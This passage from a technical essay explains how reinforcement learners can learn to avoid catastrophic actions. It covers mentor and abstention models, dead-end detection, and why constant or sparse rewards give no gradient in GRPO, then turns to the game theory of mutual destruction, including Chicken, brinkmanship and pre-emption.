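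Kosoy's learner can get more reward than a mentor who performs poorly, but it has no protection against an unsafe one. All its hypotheses imply that the mentor never enters a trap. If the mentor ever enters one, the learner assigns probability 0 to the correct hypothesis about the environment, because that hypothesis rules out the mentor's action. The remaining hypotheses all imply that the action is safe.

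The mentor could supervise instead of demonstrating, and block dangerous actions as they come up, as people have done for learners playing Atari games. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger in time, but they doubt that a mentor always can in complex environments. People avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and people might not recognise the danger if a machine started to carry one out.

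In all of these models, the mentor also answers before the next step, however long the mentor needs to think. This assumption is reasonable for a doctor who reviews a treatment plan, but much less so for a backup driver who has half a second to take over.

### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed AI system can have a human supervisor. Their learner has no mentor and can either abstain, which earns a reward of 0, or commit.

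In the model, each input is a point in $n$ dimensions, with the most familiar input at the origin, so distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity. Committing gives a positive reward at the origin, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The learner knows $L$, the amount of noise in the rewards and the length of the run, $T$.

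The algorithm draws a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divides it into small cubes. The learner always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits by default and records the average reward in each cube. It stops committing in a cube only when the average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the cube could plausibly explain it, and from then on it always abstains there.

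The learner can recover from these experiments because the assumptions limit its losses. In a run of a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. With $L = 1$, no commitment inside the region loses more than about 14, which the learner can make up in 14 good rounds. It experiments only where the assumptions guarantee that it can recover from a mistake. If the true $L$ were 100, however, the same region could contain losses of nearly 1,400.

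Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret grows at most as

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that an input lies outside the trusted region. The region grows with $T$, so $p$ tends to zero for any fixed distribution and the regret is sublinear. But a learner that always abstains forfeits at most $T$, and the bound takes a long time to beat that. With constants set to 1 and $p$ set to 0, this takes about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about $10^{20}$ in two. The result therefore shows that cautious learning is possible in principle, and gives little assurance about runs of realistic length.

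The learner needs some caution in this model. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the origin infinite, any learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input is at distance $T$. Committing might always yield 1 or always lose about $LT$, and the learner can't find out which without committing. If it never commits, it may forgo a total of $T$, and if it commits once, it may lose about $LT$. Either way, regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

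Because the region grows with the length of the run, a learner takes larger risks in a longer run. With $L = 1$, a learner with 1,000 rounds refuses an input at distance 10, because its region has a radius of only 6.9. A learner with a million rounds will try the same input and risk losing up to 10. This makes sense if the losses are money, but not if they are deaths, which a longer run cannot make up for. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops being catastrophic if $T$ is large enough, and suggest that future work could use inescapable traps instead.

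A more basic problem is that doing nothing can cause harm. A self-driving car can't safely give up control in fast traffic, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. The proof doesn't cover these cases because it sets the reward for abstaining at 0 for every input. In such cases, the algorithm would do worst on unfamiliar inputs, where it always abstains because its designers meant it to be most careful there. Designers could replace abstaining with an emergency procedure, such as pulling over, but they would need to know beforehand that the procedure works in situations nobody has foreseen.

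### Finding every unsafe action after finitely many failures

A learner that can survive some failures needs less outside help. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives such a learner a second signal, besides the reward, that shows whether damage has occurred. Its algorithm, a modified form of Q-learning (a standard way of estimating the value of actions), uses this signal to identify unsafe combinations of state and action independently of the reward, so a high reward can't compensate for damage. The algorithm can also be added to existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

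In the strict version of the problem, a policy is acceptable only if its probability of ever causing damage is exactly zero. If an action has caused damage once, its probability of doing so is above zero, so the learner can permanently rule it out in that state. The learner can also rule out any action that has led to a state where every available action is unsafe, which lets it trace a disaster back to the earlier decision that made it unavoidable.

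*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that with finitely many states and actions, this process identifies all the safe policies in finite expected time. It also covers a relaxed version that allows a limited number of damaging events per run, which would suit a robot that can withstand at most three knocks.

The number of failures is also limited if the learner is reset after each failure and never repeats an action it has ruled out. Every failure then rules out at least one new combination of state and action, so a learner with 1,000 states and five actions in each can fail at most 5,000 times. This generalises the result for the greedy learner in the worked example, which needed $k$ disasters to rule out $k$ strategies. The guarantee is useful for a robot in a padded room, but not for a learner that cannot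 recover from a failure.

Even with resets, the strict standard may be too strict, since almost any action in the real world has some tiny chance of causing damage, and the learner would eventually rule out everything. Rare dangers also take a long time to find. If an action causes damage once in a million trials, the first damage takes a million trials on average to occur, and until then the learner can't distinguish the action from a safe one.

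## What a sparse or constant reward can teach

A learner can learn only slowly from a reward that rarely differs between strategies, and it learns nothing from one that never differs. Even when the reward does differ, it may be higher for strategies that lead to a later disaster or a quicker death than for strategies that avoid disaster altogether.

### Why a constant reward has no effect

Many learners, including the language models in this section, have no table of values. Their policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training shifts these in the direction that raises the expected return, called the *policy gradient*. Let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a learner with parameters $\theta$ produces the sequence of events $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ the return from that sequence. The expected return and its gradient are

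$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(\tau).$$

If every sequence has the same return $c$, then $c$ moves outside the sum:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = c\,\nabla\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters cannot change their sum. This holds for both $c = -100$ and $c = 0$.

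In practice the learner estimates the gradient from samples, so a single update may not be zero. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses strategy A with probability 0.8 and strategy B with probability 0.2, raising the parameter makes A more likely, and both strategies give a reward of $-100$. In the usual parametrisation, trying A lowers the parameter by 20 times the learning rate, and trying B raises it by 80 times the learning rate. The average change is $-0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 80 = 0$ times the learning rate, so any drift in the learner's preference is due to chance.

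### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

Most training methods reduce this noise by subtracting some average from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, uses the average of a group. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the *group-relative advantage*

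$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Arena* that the advantages are all 0 exactly when the rewards in the group are equal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call the problems that a model always fails an "optimization dead zone".

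How often does a group contain a difference to learn from? If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

a formula that Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. For eight attempts it peaks at about 99% when $p = 1/2$. When $p$ is small, it is roughly $Gp$.

Suppose a learner declines in only one attempt in a thousand, and every other attempt ends in disaster. Declining earns more, so the reward isn't strictly constant, but with $G = 8$ only about 0.8% of groups include a case of declining. The learner goes through about a thousand disasters before it first declines. Learning speeds up after that, because about 7.7% of groups carry a signal once the learner declines in 1% of attempts.

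When disasters are rare, few groups carry a signal about the danger, because a group can carry one only if at least one of its attempts ends in disaster. If an attempt ends in disaster with probability 0.0001, about one group in 1,250 contains a disaster. The signal fades as the learner improves, because halving the probability of disaster also halves the share of informative groups. At one disaster per million attempts, the share is one group in 125,000.

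Zhou and colleagues observed both kinds of uninformative group when training an 8-billion-parameter model. Groups with only wrong answers dominated early in training, and groups with only right answers became more common as the model improved. In mathematics, a shortage of wrong answers is harmless because the model can already solve the problem. But eight safe attempts hardly distinguish a strategy with no risk from one that kills once in ten thousand attempts.

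A larger penalty doesn't make up for the rarity, because the advantage formula divides by the spread of the rewards. If one attempt ends in disaster and the other seven earn 0, the disaster has an advantage of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or a million. A large penalty can also make the training signal barely distinguish successes from ordinary failures. In a group with four rewards of 1 and four of 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. If one of the zeros becomes −100, the four successes each have an advantage of 0.39 and the three remaining zeros each have 0.36.

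### A run with no reward

Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a training run whose reward was 0.000 at all 156 steps. The checking program gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the task was so hard that the model never succeeded. Every group of answers contained only failures, so the reward produced no gradient at any step. Verma fixed this by starting with an easier task, raising the difficulty gradually, and checking before training that rewards differed within some groups.

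A flat reward is easy to misread. In another run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, 70% of the steps showed no reward. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the mixed groups in the other steps. On a third task, an arithmetic puzzle, the reward was uninformative because a length limit cut off every attempt before the answer. A limit four times as long cut off only about 3% of attempts, and the reward rose almost to its maximum. These are one practitioner's experiences, but they fit the formula and suggest checking that the scoring works before concluding that a task is impossible.

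Researchers have several ways to get a signal from groups that would otherwise have none. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints for problems where every attempt fails. Cai and colleagues first train the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher. Zhou and colleagues have another language model compare the reasoning behind attempts that earned the same reward. Like the mentors in the safety proofs, these methods give the learner information that its own reward doesn't contain.

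That help may not last once it is withdrawn. Xia and colleagues prove that

$$p \geq p_h\, e^{-\rho},$$

where $p_h$ and $p$ are the probabilities of success with and without the hint. The quantity $\rho$ measures how much the successful attempts depend on the hint: it is the average logarithm of how many times likelier they are with it than without it. If a learner succeeds half the time with a hint and $\rho = 3$, the bound guarantees only about 2.5% without one. A learner that reliably declines when someone reminds it of the option might therefore rarely decline by itself.

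### Learning to delay disaster or to die early

A fixed penalty for disaster can favor some strategies over others without teaching the learner to avoid disaster. Suppose disaster is certain and carries a penalty of 100, but the learner can influence when it comes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalty is $100 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 90$ for a disaster at step 10 and about 37 for one at step 100, so the learner learns to delay. Delay may be valuable if somebody can use the time to find a way out, but the learner would delay just as much if nobody could. Without discounting, the penalty is 100 in both cases and the reward is constant again.

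Discounting can also make a ruinous strategy look better than declining. Suppose a strategy earns 1 per step until a disaster at step $n$ costs 100. Its return is

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^n}{1 - 0.99} - 100 \times 0.99^n = 100 - 200 \times 0.99^n,$$

which is positive once $n$ reaches 69. If declining earns 0, the learner prefers any strategy of this kind whose disaster is at least 69 steps away. For a disaster at step 100, the return is about +27. The learner has estimated everything correctly and still chooses ruin.

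A penalty for each step creates the opposite incentive. Designers often add one so that the learner doesn't waste time. If the penalty is 1 per step and 20 for dying, and the goal is 50 steps away, then reaching the goal scores -50 and dying immediately scores -20, so dying early is better. Raising the penalty for dying to 60 would solve the problem here, but not in a task that takes 200 steps. Designers can also penalize the steps that lead to disaster instead of only the disaster itself.

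Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study the same trade-off in planning, where the agent already knows the probability of every outcome. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and their consequences.) In one of their examples, a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. A risky action costs 1 but has a 50% chance of leading to a state from which the goal is unreachable, which adds a penalty of 4. The risky action's expected cost is $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$, so the planner is indifferent between certain success and a 50% chance of success.

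A finite penalty can even make a state from which the agent can reach the goal look worse than one from which it can't. Suppose the penalty for failure is 20, and the only action available costs 2.1 and has a 10% chance of reaching the goal. The expected cost is $2.1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 20.1$, slightly more than the cost of failing immediately. Kolobov and colleagues show that this can happen with any finite penalty. They avoid it by letting the agent give up and take the penalty whenever continuing would cost at least as much.

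Their example is a trip to a concert in another city. If the trip becomes too expensive, it makes sense to stay home and lose the price of the ticket. This works because the loss from missing a concert can be measured in money. If the penalty stands for death or war, an agent following the same rule will accept the disaster whenever avoiding it would lose more reward than the penalty.

### Why an infinite penalty may rank nothing

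An infinite penalty rules out such bargains if some policy is certain to avoid disaster, because that policy has a finite expected return, while any policy that risks disaster has an expected return of negative infinity.

But if every policy carries some risk of an infinite loss, every policy has an infinite expected loss, whether the risk is 1% or 99%. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries some lethal risk and the climbers may value their lives infinitely. A planner that compares routes by expected loss then has no reason to prefer a careful route to a reckless one, because the infinite penalty acts as another constant reward.

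They solve this by comparing policies in two stages. The planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then chooses the one with the lowest cost, counting only successful attempts. A policy with a 99% chance of success beats one with a 98% chance, whatever the difference in cost.

They also prove that a large enough finite penalty leads to the same choices. In the coin-flip example, the safe action is better whenever the penalty exceeds a threshold of 4. They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, though they say a good guess is usually easy. In their tests on two standard sets of planning problems, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than planning in two stages. If the penalty is too low, however, the chosen policy's chance of success can be arbitrarily small.

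When a planner compares probabilities of success first, its choice depends heavily on how the goal is defined. If only reaching the summit counts as success, staying at home has a success probability of 0, and the planner will prefer even a very dangerous climb. If coming home alive also counts, staying at home has a probability of 1, and the planner never climbs. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether declining the climb counts as success.

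### Detecting when disaster has become certain

A learner can estimate danger separately from all other penalties and rewards. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) developed a way to do this for environments with many *dead-ends*, states that lead to a bad final outcome with probability 1, whatever the learner does. That outcome may arrive only after many more steps. If good rewards are also far away, ordinary exploration can take a prohibitively long time, a problem they call the "bridge effect".

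Their method uses a second reward signal. The learner receives −1 when it enters a bad final state and 0 at every other step, and the discount factor is 1, so the return is −1 if the run ends badly and 0 if it doesn't. The value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then doing everything possible to avoid a bad final state, is minus the probability of reaching one anyway. This value is −1 if and only if a bad final state is certain after that action.

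Such a sparse signal can give an early warning, as in the case of a climber sliding down an icy slope towards a cliff. At the edge, every movement leads to the fall, so every action has a value of −1. One step earlier, every action leads to the edge, so these actions also have a value of −1, even though their immediate reward is 0. The same reasoning extends back to the top of the slope, where the climber can still walk away. Walking away has a value of 0, so the top isn't a dead-end, but stepping onto the ice has a value of −1 however long the slide is.

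This works only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping onto the ice would have a value of about −0.37 if a fatal fall were certain to follow a hundred steps later. An action with a 37% chance of immediate death would have the same value, so the learner couldn't distinguish the two.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, also prove that a gap separates −1 from the value of every action that doesn't make disaster certain. A learner with imperfect estimates can therefore still recognise dead-ends with a suitable threshold. In a small test world called Life-Gate, the agent could wander through a region of dead-ends for a random number of steps before it died. Before training was complete, the estimated values were close to −1 across almost all of the region, and a threshold of −0.7 separated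 most of the dead-ends from other states.

The learner needs examples of disaster to make these estimates. In Life-Gate it could get them by dying repeatedly in simulation, while the 2021 paper also reports a search for dead-ends in hospital patients' records. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use dead-ends as the boundary between safe and unsafe states, because more cautious methods leave the learner too little room to explore.

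### Limiting how often the learner takes a risk

Besides detecting dead-ends, the values can limit how often the learner chooses a dangerous action. The rule is

$$\pi(s,a) \leq 1 + Q_D^*(s,a),$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. The right-hand side is the best remaining chance of avoiding the bad outcome, so an action that makes disaster certain has a cap of 0.

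Suppose an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end and is otherwise safe. Its value is −0.8, so the learner may choose it at most 20% of the time. Now suppose that a quarter of the cases that avoid the dead-end still end badly despite the best possible decisions. The total probability of disaster is then $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$, which lowers the cap to 15%.

Fatemi and colleagues call a policy that respects these caps "secure", but that doesn't make it safe. In the first case, a learner that takes the action 20% of the time has a $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ chance of entering a dead-end on each visit to the state. If all its other actions are safe, it has about an 83% chance of entering one within ten visits. An action with a 50% risk is even worse, since its cap allows a 25% chance per visit. The rule helps a learner that can reset after a failure waste less time in dead-ends,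 but a learner that can't reset needs a much stricter rule.

Sometimes no policy can respect the caps. If a state offers only two actions and each has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, each has a cap of 20%. Their probabilities can then total at most 40%, but they must add up to 100%. The theorem in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that at least one action has a value other than −1, which excludes dead-ends but not this case. Adding a safe option to decline both actions would solve the problem, because its value would be 0 and its cap 100%.

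### Why averages are a poor guide to avoidance

The dead-end values are still averages, and *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) argues that estimates of average reward aren't always suitable for learning to avoid something reliably. In its example, action *a* always earns 1, while action *b* earns either 5 or −10. If the two outcomes are equally common, *b* earns −2.5 on average, so *a* is better. But suppose *b* earns 5 the first 800 times, −10 the next 800 times, and so on.

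Ameloot simulated Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.25 in this environment. The estimated value of *b* rose and fell with every change and never settled. A learning rate that shrinks over time can make estimates converge, but it makes the learner slower to respond to new experience and doesn't guarantee how accurate the estimates are at any moment.

The simulation alternated between the two actions regardless of their estimated values, which understates how well Q-learning can do. With the update rule from the worked example, a greedy learner that valued *b* at 5 would lower the estimate to 1.25 after the first loss and to −1.56 after the second. It would then choose *a* and never return to *b*. A learner that keeps exploring would have more trouble, because after the next change, five good results would be enough to raise its estimate of *b* above that of *a* again.

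Rare disasters cause a similar problem. Suppose an action causes disaster once in 10,000 trials, with a reward of −1, and otherwise earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, a disaster lowers the estimate from 0 to −0.25, but after twenty safe trials it is back to −0.0008. In a dead-end, by contrast, every trial ends in disaster, so the estimate falls from 0 to −0.94 after ten trials and keeps approaching −1. This kind of learning is therefore much better at recognising certain disaster than a small risk of it.

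Ameloot's alternative, *A-learning*, uses permanent warnings instead of averages. Like the algorithm of Castellano and colleagues, it rules out an action after the first bad signal and traces the danger back to earlier actions. In the example, it would reject *b* after the first loss, however many gains came before. An earlier algorithm by Heger (1994) is similar. It records the highest cost each action has caused and chooses the action for which this is lowest.

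Ameloot proves that the set of actions A-learning permits eventually stops changing, and that A-learning never rules out a way to avoid all bad signals from the starting state, if one exists. Unlike the algorithm of Castellano and colleagues, A-learning doesn't need to observe the complete state. The agent sees only certain features of each situation, and situations can share a feature, so one bad experience can count as a warning in several. Very rare dangers are as much of a problem for A-learning as for the other algorithm.

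## Game theory of mutual destruction

When a learner shares its environment with another player, whether a strategy ends in ruin can depend on what that player does. Game theory studies such situations. Several different kinds of game can end in mutual destruction, and a learner can easily learn from experience to avoid it in some of them but hardly at all in others.

### Why zero-sum scoring cannot express universal loss

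In a *zero-sum* game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Georgiou (2015) says in *Elements of Game Theory* that most military problems can be modelled this way, as can board games like chess. A nuclear war that destroys both sides can't be, because if each side loses 100, the payoffs add up to −200. Since the total in a zero-sum game is always zero, no outcome can be worse for every player than another outcome.

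A designer could model such a war as a zero-sum game by scoring each side on its lead over the other. Mutual destruction with equal losses would then score 0 for both sides, the same as peace. If one side lost 100 and the other lost 90, the second would score +10, and a learner trained to play that side would prefer the war to peace. Tic-tac-toe is also zero-sum, so WOPR could learn from its drawn games that neither player can win, but not that both can lose.

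### A move that ruins everyone

Suppose one player has a button that makes both players lose 100, whatever the other player does, while not pressing it never loses more than 1. Pressing it is *strictly dominated*, which means that another option is better against every possible move by the opponent. A player who knows the payoffs can rule out the button without trying it, and a greedy learner stops pressing it after one trial, as in the worked example. The learner has no reason to try it again when the opponent changes strategy, because not pressing is still better.

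The argument is weaker if both players have such a button. When the opponent presses, both lose 100 whatever the first player does. Pressing is therefore only *weakly dominated*, which means it is never better than holding back and is worse only when the opponent also holds back. If both players get 0 when neither presses, and the opponent presses in 99% of rounds, a learner that never presses loses 99 per round on average and one that always presses loses 100. If the opponent always presses, the learner gets the same reward whatever it does and so learns nothing. Both players pressing is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

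### Chicken

In Chicken, each player either yields or dares, and they crash only if both dare. Each player loses $L$ in a crash, where $L > 1$. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player yields | Second player dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First player yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **First player dares** | +1, −1 | −L, −L |

Yielding is better against an opponent who is certain to dare, because it loses 1 while daring loses $L$. If the opponent is certain to yield, daring is better because it earns 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomness, in which one player always dares and the other always yields. Both players always yielding is never an equilibrium, however large $L$ is, because either could gain 1 by daring.

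There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If the opponent dares with probability $q$, daring is worth $(1-q) - qL$ and yielding is worth $-q$. The two are equal when

$$1 - q - qL = -q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1}{L}.$$

Let $L$ be each player's loss from a crash. If both players dare with probability $1/L$, neither can gain by changing, and they crash with probability $1/L^2$. On average, that is once in 10,000 rounds when $L = 100$ and once in a million when $L = 1{,}000$. A learner at this equilibrium therefore experiences crashes less often when they are more severe. The average loss per round from crashes also falls as $L$ grows, since $L \times 1/L^2 = 1/L$.

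This makes the danger hard to learn from experience. With $L = 100$, a learner at the mixed equilibrium has about a 90% chance of seeing no crash in 1,000 rounds. It dares about ten times in those rounds, and if there is no crash, it wins each time. It then averages +1 for daring and slightly less than 0 for yielding, which gives it reason to dare more often. If both players raise their probability of daring to 5%, they crash on average once in 400 rounds, and the expected payoff from daring falls to about −4.

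The mixed equilibrium is also unstable when two players learn separately. If one dares slightly more often than $1/L$, the other does best to yield every time, and the first then does best to dare every time. Simulations are needed to find out whether learning programs reach this safe but one-sided outcome before they crash. A larger $L$ makes yielding more attractive to a player who expects the other to dare, so it also helps a player who can convince the opponent that they will dare.

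### Retaliation when everything is already lost

Suppose a nuclear attack has destroyed a country that can still retaliate. Its payoff is −100 whether or not it retaliates, so it has no reason to prefer either option. A reinforcement learner in its position would get the same reward either way, so training would not change its tendency to retaliate.

A threat of retaliation is hard to believe because the attacker can see that revenge would gain the victim nothing. If retaliation also harmed the victim's few survivors, not retaliating would be strictly better. Game theorists exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out by requiring an equilibrium to be *subgame-perfect*. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy remains best from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

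When retaliation makes no difference to the victim, however, subgame perfection doesn't rule it out, and a small perceived chance of it is enough to deter an attack. If the attacker gains 10 when the victim doesn't retaliate and loses 100 when it does, it faces the same payoffs as a player who dares in the two-player version of the worked example. Attacking is therefore a bad choice once the probability of retaliation exceeds 1/11.

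### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat of nuclear war over a smaller dispute is harder to believe, because the country making it still has everything to lose. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed brinkmanship, which means creating a shared risk of disaster instead of threatening to cause one deliberately. Schelling (1980) calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* explains it with two people at the edge of a cliff, where a fall would kill both. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one starts leaping up and down, a gust of wind or a loss of balance might send both over the edge.

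Suppose country A would lose 2 by giving way in a dispute, country B would lose 1 by giving way, and each would lose 100 in a war. Neither would start a war on purpose. But A could take a step that carries a 1.5% risk of war, an expected loss of 1.5 for each country. A would rather bear this risk than lose 2, so its threat to take the step is believable. B would rather give way and lose 1 than bear the risk. The dispute becomes a contest over who will accept more risk. The political scientist Robert Powell later analysed such contests mathematically, including crises in which neither side knows how far the other will go.

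Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that the risk should still be as small as possible because a threat may fail, or the disaster may happen by accident. If threats always worked, their size wouldn't matter, because nobody would have to carry them out. Their model of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, suggests that the two sides came very close to the brink.

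Winning a crisis by risking war can teach a learner the wrong lesson, because a win at a 1.5% risk of war looks the same as a win at no risk. A learner that runs that risk in each of twenty crises has about a 74% chance of avoiding war in all of them. It would then have experienced only successes, with no evidence of how dangerous they were.

Scholars disagree about what makes brinkmanship risky. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility that leaders will lose control and stumble into war. If they keep control, the threat seems to lose its force. Pauly and McDermott argue that a risk of catastrophe can remain even when leaders still have a choice, because emotions make their decisions under pressure unpredictable. For a reinforcement learner, the probability of disaster may therefore change with the opponent's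 state of mind, which makes estimates from past crises less reliable.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

When deterrence works, nobody attacks, so nobody finds out whether the victim would have retaliated. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) analyzes this problem in general. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best according to their beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about how opponents would respond to moves that nobody makes. Since players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs, they can repeat the same mistake forever. The greedy learner that always declined because of its low starting values was in a one-player version of this situation.

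Fudenberg and Levine's later paper *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) describes a game in which three players move in turn. Each can pass or stop the game. A player who stops gets 1 and the others get 0. If all three pass, each gets 2. Suppose the third player would pass, but the second wrongly expects the third to stop and would therefore stop first. The first player correctly predicts that the second would stop, and so stops immediately. The second player never sees what the third would have done, so the mistake persists and no one gets the 2.

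The paper also examines which false beliefs can survive when players are willing to experiment. If people believe that lightning strikes criminals, patient young people will commit a few crimes, discover that it doesn't, and keep committing them. The Babylonian Code of Hammurabi relied on a more durable belief. An accused person had to jump into a river, and the accuser was put to death if the accused survived. As long as people believe that the river spares the innocent, nobody wants to make a false accusation. An accuser can test this belief only after a crime, and crimes are rare because criminals expect punishment. Even a patient accuser has little reason to experiment, because it may be a long time before they can use what they learn.

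By this reasoning, a patient attacker would test a false belief about retaliation, because a single attack would show whether the rival retaliates. But the model assumes that players can survive such tests. A country that attacks its rival might not survive to use what it learns, so it has no reason to run the test, and the false belief could last indefinitely. This may prevent a war, but the peace then depends on a belief that might be false.

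A player who knows the opponent's payoffs can correct some of these beliefs without an experiment, and Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of the equilibrium that takes this knowledge into account. An attacker who knows that retaliation would leave the victim even worse off can conclude that the victim won't retaliate. But if retaliation makes no difference to the victim, the attacker can't tell from the victim's payoffs whether it will retaliate.

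The 1993 paper also claimed that under certain conditions a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which the relevant beliefs are correct. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved that theorem with a counterexample.

### How costly threats survive learning

A learner may also keep a threat that would hurt it to carry out. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) shows this with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Refusing a positive offer is weakly dominated, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer offers almost nothing and the responder accepts.

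In a simulation of the ultimatum game, large populations of proposers and responders divided a sum of 40, and more successful strategies spread. Offers were whole numbers from 1 to 40, and all strategies were equally common at the start. A small share of players kept adopting strategies at random. This randomness is called noise. When both populations were equally noisy, the most common offer settled at 7. When responders were ten times noisier than proposers, it settled at 9. It fell to 1 only when responders were much less noisy than proposers.

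A simpler version with two offers explains the result. A high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both 0 otherwise. Let $x$ be the share of proposers who make the high offer and $y$ the share of responders who would accept a low one. Without noise, $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(1-x).$$

The factor $1-x$ is the share of low offers. When low offers are rare, responders hardly ever lose anything by being willing to refuse them, so there is almost no pressure to give up that willingness. As long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept a low offer, it earns less than 2 on average, so proposers avoid it.

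This is also a simple model of deterrence, in which a low offer is an attack and a refusal is retaliation that also hurts the victim. Noise among attackers undermines deterrence, because victims learn from each attack that retaliating hurts them. Deterrence can survive if there is also noise among victims, which keeps reintroducing the willingness to retaliate. In the two-offer game, the threat survives small amounts of noise only if responders are about six times noisier than proposers. If the prize for an accepted low offer rises from 3 to 5, the threat doesn't survive at all, because low offers earn 2.5 on average even when half the responders refuse.

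Gale and colleagues argue that responders are probably noisier, because people pay less attention when little is at stake. But they expect random shocks to eventually bring even these populations to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their model also needs many repeated encounters, whereas nuclear powers have had only a few serious crises.

### Pre-emption when everyone shares the disaster

Fear of disaster usually favours waiting, but it has no effect on the choice if waiting is just as dangerous. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who can each be the first to deploy a dangerous technology. Deployment costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ it works and the first player wins a prize $V$. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player $D$. In the simplest case, the loser gets no share of the prize, and a player who waits knows that the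 rival will deploy with the same risk. The payoffs are

$$\text{act: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{wait: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The term $(1-\pi)D$ is the same whether or not the player acts, so it cancels when the player compares the two options. Acting is therefore better whenever $V > I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. A constant reward has no effect on a learner for the same reason.

For example, let $\pi = 0.5$, $I = 1$, $D = 100$ and $V = 50$. Acting is worth $25 - 50 - 1 = -26$ and waiting is worth −50, so the player acts despite expecting a loss. If $D$ doubles, the payoffs fall to −76 and −100, but acting is still better by 24. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With $D = 100$, it covers every prize between 2, where acting becomes better than waiting, and 102, where acting stops being a loss. A larger $D$ raises only the upper limit, so it widens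 the region.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the strike destroys the opponent's weapons before they can be used, and $V$ is the value of winning. If both sides can retaliate, waiting preserves the peace and is worth 0. A strike is worthwhile only if $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I > 0$, or

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

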